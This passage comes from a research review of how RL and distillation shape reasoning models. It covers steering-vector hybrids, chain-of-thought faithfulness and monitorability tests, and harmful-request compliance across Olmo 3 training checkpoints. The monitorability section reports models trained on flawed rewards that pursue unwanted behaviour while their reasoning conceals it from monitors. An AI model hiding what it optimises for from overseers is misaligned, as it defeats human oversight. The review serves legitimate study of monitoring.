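For the distilled model, the recovered share is $(78.4-69.4)/(97.6-69.4) = 9.0/28.2$, or about 32%. For the RL model, it is $(95.5-69.5)/(97.2-69.5) = 26.0/27.7$, or about 94%. The two gaps are almost the same size, so a smaller gap doesn't explain the RL hybrid's higher share. The 17-point difference between the hybrids is also far too large to be chance on a test of several hundred questions. Something about the distilled model makes it harder to imitate by steering this base model.

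### How much could a better prompt recover?

The base model's score of about 69% is surprisingly low for grade-school problems. In the ICML version, the base and hybrid models received only the question and a cue to answer, while the trained models were also told to reason step by step. The team chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning in the hybrid would come from the vectors. The gap between the base and trained models therefore includes any gain a better prompt would have given the base model.

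The earlier version gives an idea of how much that is. There the base and hybrid models also received an instruction to explain their reasoning step by step, with these results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Trained model | Benchmark | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GSM8K | 92.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH500 | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
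| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 92.6% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH500 | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The base model scored 92.6% on GSM8K with the fuller prompt, about 23 points higher than with the bare prompt. Other changes to the evaluation may have contributed, but the distilled model's score differs by less than three points between the versions, so the prompt is the most likely cause of most of the difference.

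This changes what we can conclude from the 32% and 94%. Most of what the RL hybrid recovered on GSM8K is ordinary step-by-step working, which a single sentence in the prompt also produces. Measured from 92.6%, the RL hybrid would have closed 2.9 of the remaining 4.6 points, and a gap that small is hard to measure reliably. The distilled hybrid scored 78.4%, well below what the base model scored with the prompt alone, so its low recovery means that the vectors failed to bring out an ability the base model clearly had.

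The kinds of steps the hybrids used support the same conclusion. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B on MATH500, the most common category was "Performing Calculations", with 37% of steered positions, followed by "Numeric Calculation Steps" with 12%. In the 0.5B RL pair, "Answer Declarations" accounted for 28%, so some of the recovery there may come from stating the answer in a usable form. Backtracking and checking, the behaviours people most associate with reasoning models, don't dominate in any RL pair. In one of the team's examples, the 32B hybrid rejects its first estimate and finds the right answer, but these benchmark scores don't measure how often that happens.

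### Why distilled models may be harder to steer towards

One plausible reason is the teacher's style. The vectors are trained to reproduce the trained model's exact next tokens, including its wording. Huan and colleagues found that an RL-trained model mostly writes tokens that its base model already ranks highly, so the vectors can concentrate on the few places where the two models differ. A model distilled from R1 also restates questions and comments on its own thinking in R1's style. In the hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, "Problem Restatement" took 82% of the steered positions on MATH500 and "Metacognitive Markers" another 17%. Because these two categories took nearly all the steering, the base model may have picked up R1's style but little of its problem-solving.

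The training data could have made this worse. The team cut the trained models' solutions off at 2,048 tokens, but the mathematics traces used to train DeepSeek's distilled models averaged about 6,100. The team may therefore have trained a distilled model's vectors mostly on the opening of each trace, before much of the checking and revision. The cap would have favoured the RL models if they wrote shorter solutions to these questions.

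A hybrid built from the six-arm design's RL-trace SFT arm, which is trained to imitate the RL model's text, would help show whether the low recovery comes from the teacher's text or from supervised training. If it recovered as much as the Zero-RL hybrid, the teacher's text would be the better explanation.

### How much does the trained model contribute?

The hybrid depends on a trained model reading every token, so some of its performance may come from the trained model rather than from abilities in the base model. The trained model had an especially active role in the earlier method, where the hybrid tried several steering settings at each steered position and kept the token to which the trained model gave the highest probability. Widening the range of settings raised the Llama hybrid's GSM8K score from 54.6% to 63.4%. In the ICML version, the small network sets the steering strength instead,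 so the trained model no longer selects tokens this way.

In the earlier version, the team ran three controls on MATH500 to test how much depends on the particular vectors and their timing. Qwen2.5-32B was the base model and QwQ-32B the trained one. That version's hybrid also had a general "bias" vector, trained on whole reasoning traces rather than on one category.

| Condition | MATH500 |
|---|---|
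| Base model | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, random directions for the categories | 77.2% |
| General vector, trained directions at random moments | 77.8% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

The general vector alone gave 13.4 of the hybrid's 21 points. Adding the category vectors gave about seven more, but only when the trained model chose among them. This supports the claim that timing matters, but timing explains about a third of the gain. The rest seems to come from a general push towards writing like a reasoning model.

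The ICML version has four negative controls, but only for the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, so they can't show whether the small gains in the distilled pairs exceed what arbitrary steering would produce.

A more direct form of help is to let the reasoning model write some of the tokens itself. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, measured at each position how improbable the base model's likely next tokens were under a reasoning model:

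$$s_t = -\sum_{y} p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x_t)\,\log p_{\text{reasoning}}(y \mid x_t)$$

When this score spiked, the reasoning model wrote one token and then the base model continued. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base and R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the guide, replacing about 20% of tokens recovered about 91% of the pass@8 gap. The steering vectors in the ICML version recovered almost nothing on the same pair, although the team steered a similar share of tokens (17.6% on GSM8K and 12.5% on MATH500).

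The comparison shows that the Llama base can produce much better answers than it did with the vectors. It doesn't show that the base model supplied the missing reasoning, because a written token can contain part of the solution. Shen and colleagues emphasize that planning words, such as "wait", "let" and "therefore", were 17.6 times as common among the replaced tokens as in the base model's own text. But these words made up a third of the replaced tokens that they could classify, and the rest were numbers, symbols and other parts of calculations.

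In their main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 13.0% on six mathematics benchmarks on its own and 52.4% when the guide, the much larger Qwen3-8B, wrote about 13% of its tokens. The 0.6B reasoning model averaged 43.4%, so the recovery, by the same formula as before, was 130%. A base model can't recover more than the whole gap by reusing what it knows, so the guide must have added something. The choice of positions also mattered. Replacing 25% of tokens at random raised the average to only 26.4%, while replacing about 4% at the spikes raised it to 29.1%.

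*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) swaps tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and RL models trained from it, so it doesn't need a larger guide. It first compares the models' next-token probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of $\log 2$. On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the SimpleRL-Zoo model and more than 83% for the DAPO model. The DAPO figure is more informative because that model's answers are several times as long as the base model's, while the SimpleRL-Zoo model's are about the same length.

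Inserting a small share of the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gain from RL, and inserting a similarly small share of base-model tokens into the RL model's answers brought its score down to the base level. Where the models differed, RL had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. SFT of the same base changed probabilities at many more positions, throughout the answer.

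These results fit the idea that RL changes a few important choices and leaves the rest as they were in the base model. They are better evidence than the Qwen3-8B experiments because the two models here have the same size and pretraining. But the RL model used all its information about the problem to choose the inserted tokens, so the results don't settle whether RL only sharpens a base model.

### Models trained by imitation and then by RL

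QwQ-32B was trained with SFT and then RL. In the ICML version, its hybrid behaves like those of the distilled models and has a similar share of steered tokens, at 28.6% on GSM8K and 22.7% on MATH500. This is about twice the share for Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The later RL stage evidently didn't make the model write like its base again.

Developers usually combine distillation and RL, as DeepSeek did for R1 and Ai2 for Olmo 3 Think. Findings about Open-Reasoner-Zero may generalize poorly to these models, even though they also went through RL. Distilled models might be the closer stand-in for production systems in this respect.

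That inference rests on one model, and QwQ's developers have not released a version from before its RL stage that would show what SFT contributed. The result also changed between versions of the study. In the earlier version, QwQ was the main example of an RL-trained model, and its hybrid recovered 91% of the MATH500 gap, the highest figure in the paper. The later version puts QwQ in a separate group for mixed training. Because the same base and trained model gave such different results when the steering method and prompts changed, low recovery shouldn't be taken as evidence that a production pipeline teaches new ways of reasoning.

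MiMo-7B would allow a better test because its SFT, RL-Zero and SFT-then-RL checkpoints share a base model. If the SFT-then-RL model resembled the SFT model and the RL-Zero model did not, QwQ's result would be much easier to attribute to imitation before RL.

### A backtracking direction in a base model

Distillation may reuse parts of the base model even when steering fails to reproduce the trained model's behaviour. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They collected 300 of its reasoning traces, used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked, and ran both the distilled model and its Llama-3.1-8B base on the same text. They computed a steering vector from each model by taking its average activation 8 to 13 tokens before a backtrack, roughly the start of the preceding sentence, and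 subtracting its average over the traces.

Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack more, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something useful for deciding when to backtrack, and that fine-tuning connected this representation to the behaviour. On this view, distillation puts an existing representation to a new use, whereas the hybrid study claims that the base model can already perform the behaviour when something triggers it.

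When the team projected the base model's vector onto the vocabulary, it didn't directly favour words like "wait", which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the vector just makes those words more likely. Adding the vector also increased backtracking clearly more than adding random noise or vectors for other kinds of reasoning step, although noise increased it somewhat. It is unclear what the vector represents. It is active across much of the text and doesn't reliably indicate when the model will backtrack, so it is probably only part of the mechanism.

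The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same direction. Some similarity is expected, since both vectors come from the same text and from models that share a starting point. The failure to steer the base model is limited evidence that it can't backtrack, because Ward and colleagues used differences between averages. Vectors optimized for the base model, like those in the hybrid study, might have worked better. The study shows that distillation can reuse a representation, but it has no RL-trained model for comparison, so it can't show whether RL does so more or less often.

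### What a base model needs before RL

If RL works mainly by reinforcing existing behaviours, a base model that rarely shows them should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with four behaviours:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working.
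- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired answer.

The task was Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same RL procedure for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. Qwen's improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking, which remained rare in Llama.

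To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these behaviours, and then repeated the RL. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, so the improvement didn't depend on correct examples. When Llama was instead fine-tuned on empty reasoning or on placeholder text of the same length, it reached only about 30–35% after RL, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

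After fine-tuning on examples of all four behaviours, RL increased the model's backtracking and verification but reduced its subgoal setting and backward chaining. Late in its own training, Qwen began trying one combination after another without saying that the previous one had failed. Counting phrases such as "let's check" would miss this kind of search.

This is strong evidence that existing behaviours help RL succeed, at least on one game with two small models. It also complicates the idea that distillation teaches behaviours while RL reuses them. Llama benefited from RL after briefly being trained to imitate another model, so the behaviours RL reinforced came from distillation. Qwen already had them, perhaps because similar text was common in its pretraining data.

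A further experiment supports that possibility. Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for the four behaviours, and RL then raised its performance to about Qwen's level. When they instead used a control set with few of the behaviours, RL brought little improvement. Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten both sets into the same format, so neither the format nor Qwen's general style can explain the difference.

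The choice of base model may therefore explain part of the contrast between the hybrids. All four zero-RL models in the hybrid study came from the Qwen2.5 family, where these behaviours seem common, while the Llama hybrid recovered almost nothing. Building a hybrid from Llama-3.1-8B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version would show whether high recovery is typical of zero-RL or specific to Qwen. However, RL improved that Llama model so little that the result might be hard to interpret.

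## After which method is the written reasoning a better guide to what the model does?

In the closest comparisons, written reasoning is a somewhat better guide to what the model does for models that went through RL than for purely distilled ones, but none of these comparisons isolates the training method. The reward and the training questions seem to matter at least as much as the method. RL on a flawed reward can produce a model whose reasoning gives little sign of what it has learned to do.

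Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which someone reading the reasoning can detect a particular behaviour, such as cheating on a task. The reasoning can help a reader detect such behaviour even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer.

### The cue test

The most common test of faithfulness adds a cue to the prompt. The model answers a multiple-choice question once without the cue and once with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If its answer changes to D, the cue probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should include this reason. A second language model judges whether it does.

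Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test with seven kinds of cue. When the professor cue changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. This comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because R1 also had supervised training on long traces. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek's purely distilled models would not isolate it either, because they differ from R1 in base model and size. Chua and Evans also report evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which could account for part of the non-reasoning model's low score.

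Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, used two cues, the professor's opinion and an answer placed in a block of metadata above the question. Each score is the share of cue-driven changes in answer that the model acknowledged, adjusted for changes expected by chance. The first three models in the table share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Model | Professor, CommonsenseQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CommonsenseQA | Metadata, GPQA |
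|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With the professor cue, distillation alone brings the 32B model most or all of the way to QwQ's score. With the metadata cue, QwQ scores nearly twice as high as the distilled model. This difference may come from RL or from QwQ's earlier SFT.

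The two smaller distilled models learned from the same teacher by the same method as the 32B one, but they almost never acknowledged the metadata cue. Differences in base model and size can therefore change this score as much as any difference between QwQ and its distilled counterpart.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A model can acknowledge a cue in a trace that had no influence on its answer. Researchers test whether the reasoning matters by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) does this step by step for 16 frontier models. It finds that 74% to 88% of steps were necessary to the answer in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks, and attributes this to RL. But the models come from different companies and differ in nearly everything else.

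*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with random content and measured how much accuracy fell. Separately, they added a false suggestion to the prompt ("I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer). A task counts as ideal for a model if replacing the reasoning significantly lowers accuracy and the false suggestion doesn't. Five of the six tasks were ideal for QwQ-32B, compared with three for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and three for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

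Fu and colleagues describe QwQ as relying almost entirely on RLVR and attribute its lead to that. QwQ's supervised training is one problem with this explanation, and the other main problem is the sharp line the study draws between ideal and not ideal. The false suggestion lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 2.2% on addition and 2.3% on multiplication, but only the second drop was significant, so the model counts as ideal on addition and not on multiplication. The distilled model and the Instruct model were each ideal on three of the six tasks, yet the suggestion lowered their average accuracy by 2.5% and 5.3% respectively. A small test also makes the ideal label easier to earn, because an effect that isn't detected is treated as absent. All five reasoning models in the study were ideal on FOLIO, the smallest test, which has 204 questions.

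The team also ran GRPO on two versions of Qwen2.5-3B. The percentages below are the share of accuracy lost, averaged over six tasks.

| Model | Loss from replacing the reasoning | Loss from the false suggestion | Ideal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41% | 56% | 0 |
| Base after 2,000 GRPO steps | 65% | 15% | 2 |
| Instruct | 61% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Instruct after 2,000 GRPO steps | 59% | 5.5% | 4 |

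RL made the base model's answers depend much more on its reasoning and much less on the suggestion. But the Instruct model started at about the same level or better without such RL, so much of the base model's change may come from learning to answer questions properly, which other kinds of training can also teach. The Instruct model's number of ideal tasks rose from one to four because its answers came to depend less on the suggestion. If anything, they depended slightly less on the reasoning too. The base model's progress was uneven, with 0, 1, 0 and 2 ideal tasks at successive checkpoints.

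The study's best-matched models are distilled and GRPO-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, both trained on the public dataset OpenR1-Math-220k. Fu and colleagues did not run the interventions on these models, but compared their accuracy on MATH-500 and on a version that adds irrelevant numbers to each problem. The distilled model did better on the original problems and the RL model did better on the altered ones. This is evidence about robustness, but a model can ignore irrelevant numbers without writing faithful reasoning.

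The team found a correlation of −0.68 ($p = 0.065$) between changes in this accuracy gap and changes in the number of ideal tasks during RL. That p-value is consistent with eight checkpoints, which would have to include the two starting models, whose change is zero by definition. This is too little evidence to use the accuracy gap in place of the missing interventions.

Another measure seems to favour distillation. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model for an answer before and after it reasoned. Distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which went through RL, and 25% for instruction-tuned models. The distilled models appear to rely far more on their reasoning.

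But their first answers were often no better than guesses. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 19% on CommonsenseQA without reasoning, about chance for five options, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 87%. Distillation probably left the model poor at answering without thinking first, rather than erasing that much knowledge. A random first guess among five options differs from the final answer 80% of the time, so we'd expect a high rate of change. These models need to write something before they answer, but that doesn't make what they write a faithful account of how they reach the answer.

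Lewis-Lim and colleagues also show that a trace can influence the model's answer without acknowledging the cue. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, traces that never acknowledged the cue still raised the model's confidence in the cued answer step by step. In QwQ-32B, confidence in that answer could be high from the start, even when the trace later acknowledged the cue.

### Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee useful reasoning

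Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the effect of RLVR on 40 puzzle-like tasks, starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For a trace of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability the model gives its final answer when it has to answer after the first $k$ tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

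where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. If the model is as sure of its answer at the start as at the end, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.2 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.14 (using natural logarithms).

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini reads the trace after the answer is removed, once with the question and once without it. If it gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient.

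Accuracy generally improved during RLVR, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, the final causal importance was below 0.1. Yu and colleagues then repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended up low, this training worked about as well as the original. RL had improved the model at those tasks without needing the reasoning, so the reward did not encourage the model to make its reasoning useful.

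A little distillation before RL raised both causal importance and sufficiency. The team took eight tasks where both measures were near zero and first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. Without this fine-tuning, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RL. With 64 examples, it rose to about 0.4, and sufficiency reached about 0.65. Accuracy also ended higher. Because the team picked tasks on which plain RL had done badly, a second plain run might have looked somewhat better by chance. But the effect is large, and even two or eight examples helped.

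This resembles the comparison of Zero-RL and SFT+RL in the six-arm design, but it starts from an instruction-tuned model. RL seems to preserve or strengthen informative reasoning where the model already has it. Adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward also raised both measures without lowering accuracy, so the o3-mini examples aren't the only remedy.

### When monitorability rises during RL

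*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked monitorability through 800 steps of ordinary GRPO, with rewards only for correct answers and format. Its main score multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 60% of cued answers and leaves 90% of the rest unflagged scores 0.54, and one that flags everything scores zero.

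The starting models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, had both already learned to reason at length. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that the related Qwen3-8B learned to reason through distillation, without any RL stage, and the 4B model was probably trained in a similar way. The study therefore shows what RL does after distillation. The table averages the two models' results over science, programming and general-knowledge tests.

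| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early. The first column uses the best checkpoint in each run, so some of the gain is noise, and the smallest gains may not be real. Training on instruction following, where answers must satisfy explicit constraints, helped most in the early phase. Adding it after 600 steps on the other domains gave the highest peak for both models. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

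Question difficulty also affected the score. After 400 steps on mathematics, the distilled 1.5B model averaged 0.39 when trained on easy questions and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. Raising the length limit on training answers from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, although task performance improved slightly. The result of comparing RL with distillation could therefore depend on the questions and length limit used for RL.

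Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied outputs and to greater attention to the prompt from both the reasoning and the answer. Attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall as monitorability rose. These are correlations across checkpoints, so they don't establish a mechanism, but they point to a weakness in the tests. Most tests put the cue in the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention the cue more often without depending more on its reasoning.

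As a check, the team changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and measured whether the answer changed with it. This measure mostly agreed with the monitorability score for Qwen3-4B, but agreed less for the distilled 1.5B model, especially on general-knowledge questions.

### Self-explanations across Olmo 3's training

Another approach asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

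$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is one third.

Mayne and colleagues applied this test to Olmo 3 checkpoints. NSG stayed flat or fell during pretraining, then rose through the later stages at both 7B and 32B. It peaked at 34.3% in the 32B Think model after extended RLVR. The Instruct models branch off from Think-SFT, and further SFT on Instruct data lowered NSG.

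The rise fits the idea that RL makes explanations more informative, but the model had already been through SFT and DPO before RL. The analysis doesn't include the RL-Zero models, so it can't show whether RL would do better than distillation when both start from the base model.

NSG may also rise for reasons other than self-knowledge. Explanations from other companies' models that had made the same decision were nearly as helpful. For Qwen3 models, they gave an NSG of 31.2%, compared with 34.2% for the model's own explanations. Olmo's rising score could partly mean that later checkpoints give clearer reasons for more conventional decisions. The main results also concern explanations in the final response rather than reasoning traces. The Qwen3 models' reasoning traces helped the predictor less, perhaps because they were over five times as long.

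### What the reward encourages

In all of these studies of RLVR, the reward matched the task. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't by training copies of the same model on two rewards, one that matched the task in the prompt and one that favoured a different behaviour. They used three tasks and three starting models (two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Nvidia's Nemotron), with three seeds each.

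The models trained on the flawed rewards showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for the controls. A monitor reading the traces flagged only 18% of these cases. The traces mostly discussed the task as the prompt stated it, while the outputs followed the reward. Training included no monitor and no penalty for revealing the behaviour, so the reward on outputs was enough to produce this mismatch.

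This finding limits what a cue test can establish. A cue is in the prompt, where the model can refer to it, but a flawed reward affects the model only through changes to its weights. A model could score well on cue tests and still give no sign of a bad habit it learned in training. Yan and Hewitt's remedy fits this interpretation. They had a language model infer from sampled outputs what the reward favoured, then added that description to the training prompts. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

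In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Correlation or Causation*, made monitorability itself the goal of training. They first show that a standard score can be too high because some answers that match a cue would have occurred without it. Suppose the target answer appears in 60% of runs with the cue and 20% of runs without it. The cue must then have caused at least two thirds of the target answers in runs with the cue. If the monitor flags half of all the target answers in those runs, it could be detecting anywhere from 25% to 75% of the ones the cue caused. The standard score uses the upper figure, and the team reports both. The problem barely affects Yan and Hewitt's two non-programming tasks, where the control models never showed the unwanted behaviour.

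The team trained three models in three ways. The first was SFT on traces in which a frozen copy of the model, given extra guidance, explained the role of the cue or other added information. The second was GRPO with a reward based on a monitor's judgments. The third was on-policy self-distillation, where the model wrote its own traces and the guided copy graded each token. The table gives gains on a 100-point scale, averaged over three monitors, first with the upper bound and then with the lower.

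| Model | SFT self-distillation | GRPO | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.4 / 8.0 | 5.2 / 7.8 | 6.5 / 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 / 4.8 | 2.7 / 2.3 | 2.1 / 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.6 / 8.4 | 20.0 / 15.7 | 7.3 / 4.5 |

GRPO has a clear lead only on the Mistral model. *Learning to Be Monitored* warns against ranking the methods, because they differed in data, compute and tuning. SFT made four passes through its data, while the others made one. Each method used a single training seed.

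The GRPO reward was also highest when the model did what the added information encouraged and said so, and zero when it did neither. Some of that information encouraged deception or deliberately wrong answers, so future work could check whether the trained models also became more likely to do what it encouraged.

### Which findings are about RL itself?

The best-supported conclusion about RLVR is that rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make reasoning more important to the answer or more informative to a reader. RLVR did so on some of Yu and colleagues' tasks and had the opposite effect on others, and the gains Xiong and colleagues found depended on the training data. Even *Correlation or Causation* gives mixed support to the claim that RL strengthens the link between reasoning and answer.

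The low detection rate in Yan and Hewitt's study applies to flawed rewards. A model distilled from those traces and outputs would probably learn the same mismatch between them, though Yan and Hewitt didn't test this. GRPO's gains in *Learning to Be Monitored* came with a reward designed for disclosure, and SFT also produced gains.

No one has tested whether a distilled model and a zero-RL model from the same base differ in how readily they acknowledge cues or how much they depend on their traces. A first test could compare Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT with the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, and a second could compare MiMo's SFT and RL-Zero checkpoints. The RL-trace SFT arm of the six-arm design would help explain any difference.

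Such a test needs many questions, because researchers can use only the answers that the cue changes. If a cue changes 5% of answers on a 500-question test, 25 cases remain, and an acknowledgement rate of 50% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The two models may also change their answers on different questions, so researchers should report how often each model followed the cue and compare acknowledgement rates on the questions where both followed it.

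## How does safety behaviour change along an open training pipeline?

Ai2 released Olmo 3 checkpoints from every stage of training, so researchers can run the same safety test before and after each stage. On the 7B models, SFT brings the largest drop in harmful answers, preference training (DPO) raises the rate, and the RL that follows mostly lowers it. The models trained with RL directly from the base model differ widely from one another, so the choice of reward seems to have mattered more than the use of RL.

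### Harmful requests at twelve checkpoints

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Each checkpoint answered each request once. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the final answer gave real help with the request. SORRY-Bench's own judge, based on Mistral 7B, scored the same answers separately.

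| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Think-SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think-DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct-DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
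| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, programming | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

SFT accounts for most of the safety improvement on the Think branch. The size of this improvement is uncertain because Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as raw text, without a chat format, and a base model may continue a request instead of answering it.

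After Think-SFT, DPO raised the unsafe rate by 3.3 points on SORRY-Bench and 4.4 on AILuminate, and RL then lowered it by 4.6 and 2.9. From Think-SFT to the final Think model, the rate therefore fell by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 1.5 on AILuminate. Both net changes are about one standard error or less, so comparing only these two checkpoints would miss the larger changes between them. DPO also raised the rate on both benchmarks on the Instruct branch, so the increase after DPO is unlikely to be a fluke.

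Differences of about one percentage point deserve little weight. When Latif and colleagues ran Instruct-SFT a second time with the same settings, its SORRY-Bench rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 7.6% of the final Think model's answers, while SORRY-Bench's judge flagged 34.6%. With both judges, the rate rose after DPO and fell after RL.

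Ai2 started Instruct from the Think-SFT checkpoint, although Latif and colleagues present Think and Instruct as two branches from one base that differ in data and objectives. The drop from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench therefore shows what further SFT did to a distilled reasoning model. Safety data is one likely reason for the drop. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's instruction data includes 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 preference pairs from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request.

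The final Think model is less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Some of that gap may come from reasoning before answering, regardless of training. Latif and colleagues switched thinking on and off in four Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and thinking raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points. Response length could contribute too, since Latif and colleagues let the Think models write up to 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models only 1,024. Testing the Think checkpoints with their reasoning suppressed could help separate these effects. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does this to study output variety, starting each response with an empty reasoning block.

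### Why the RL-Zero models differ so much

The five RL-Zero models share a base and a training method, yet their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench span 45 points. That range is larger than the 31-point change from the base to the final model in the Think pipeline.

The effect of RL on refusals depends on whether the reward encourages or discourages refusing. The mathematics reward does neither, so the mathematics model ended up close to the base, four points lower on SORRY-Bench and four points higher on AILuminate. For the general-chat model, another language model graded the answers. Such a grader probably gives higher scores to full, helpful answers to almost any request, which would explain why this model became more compliant than the base.

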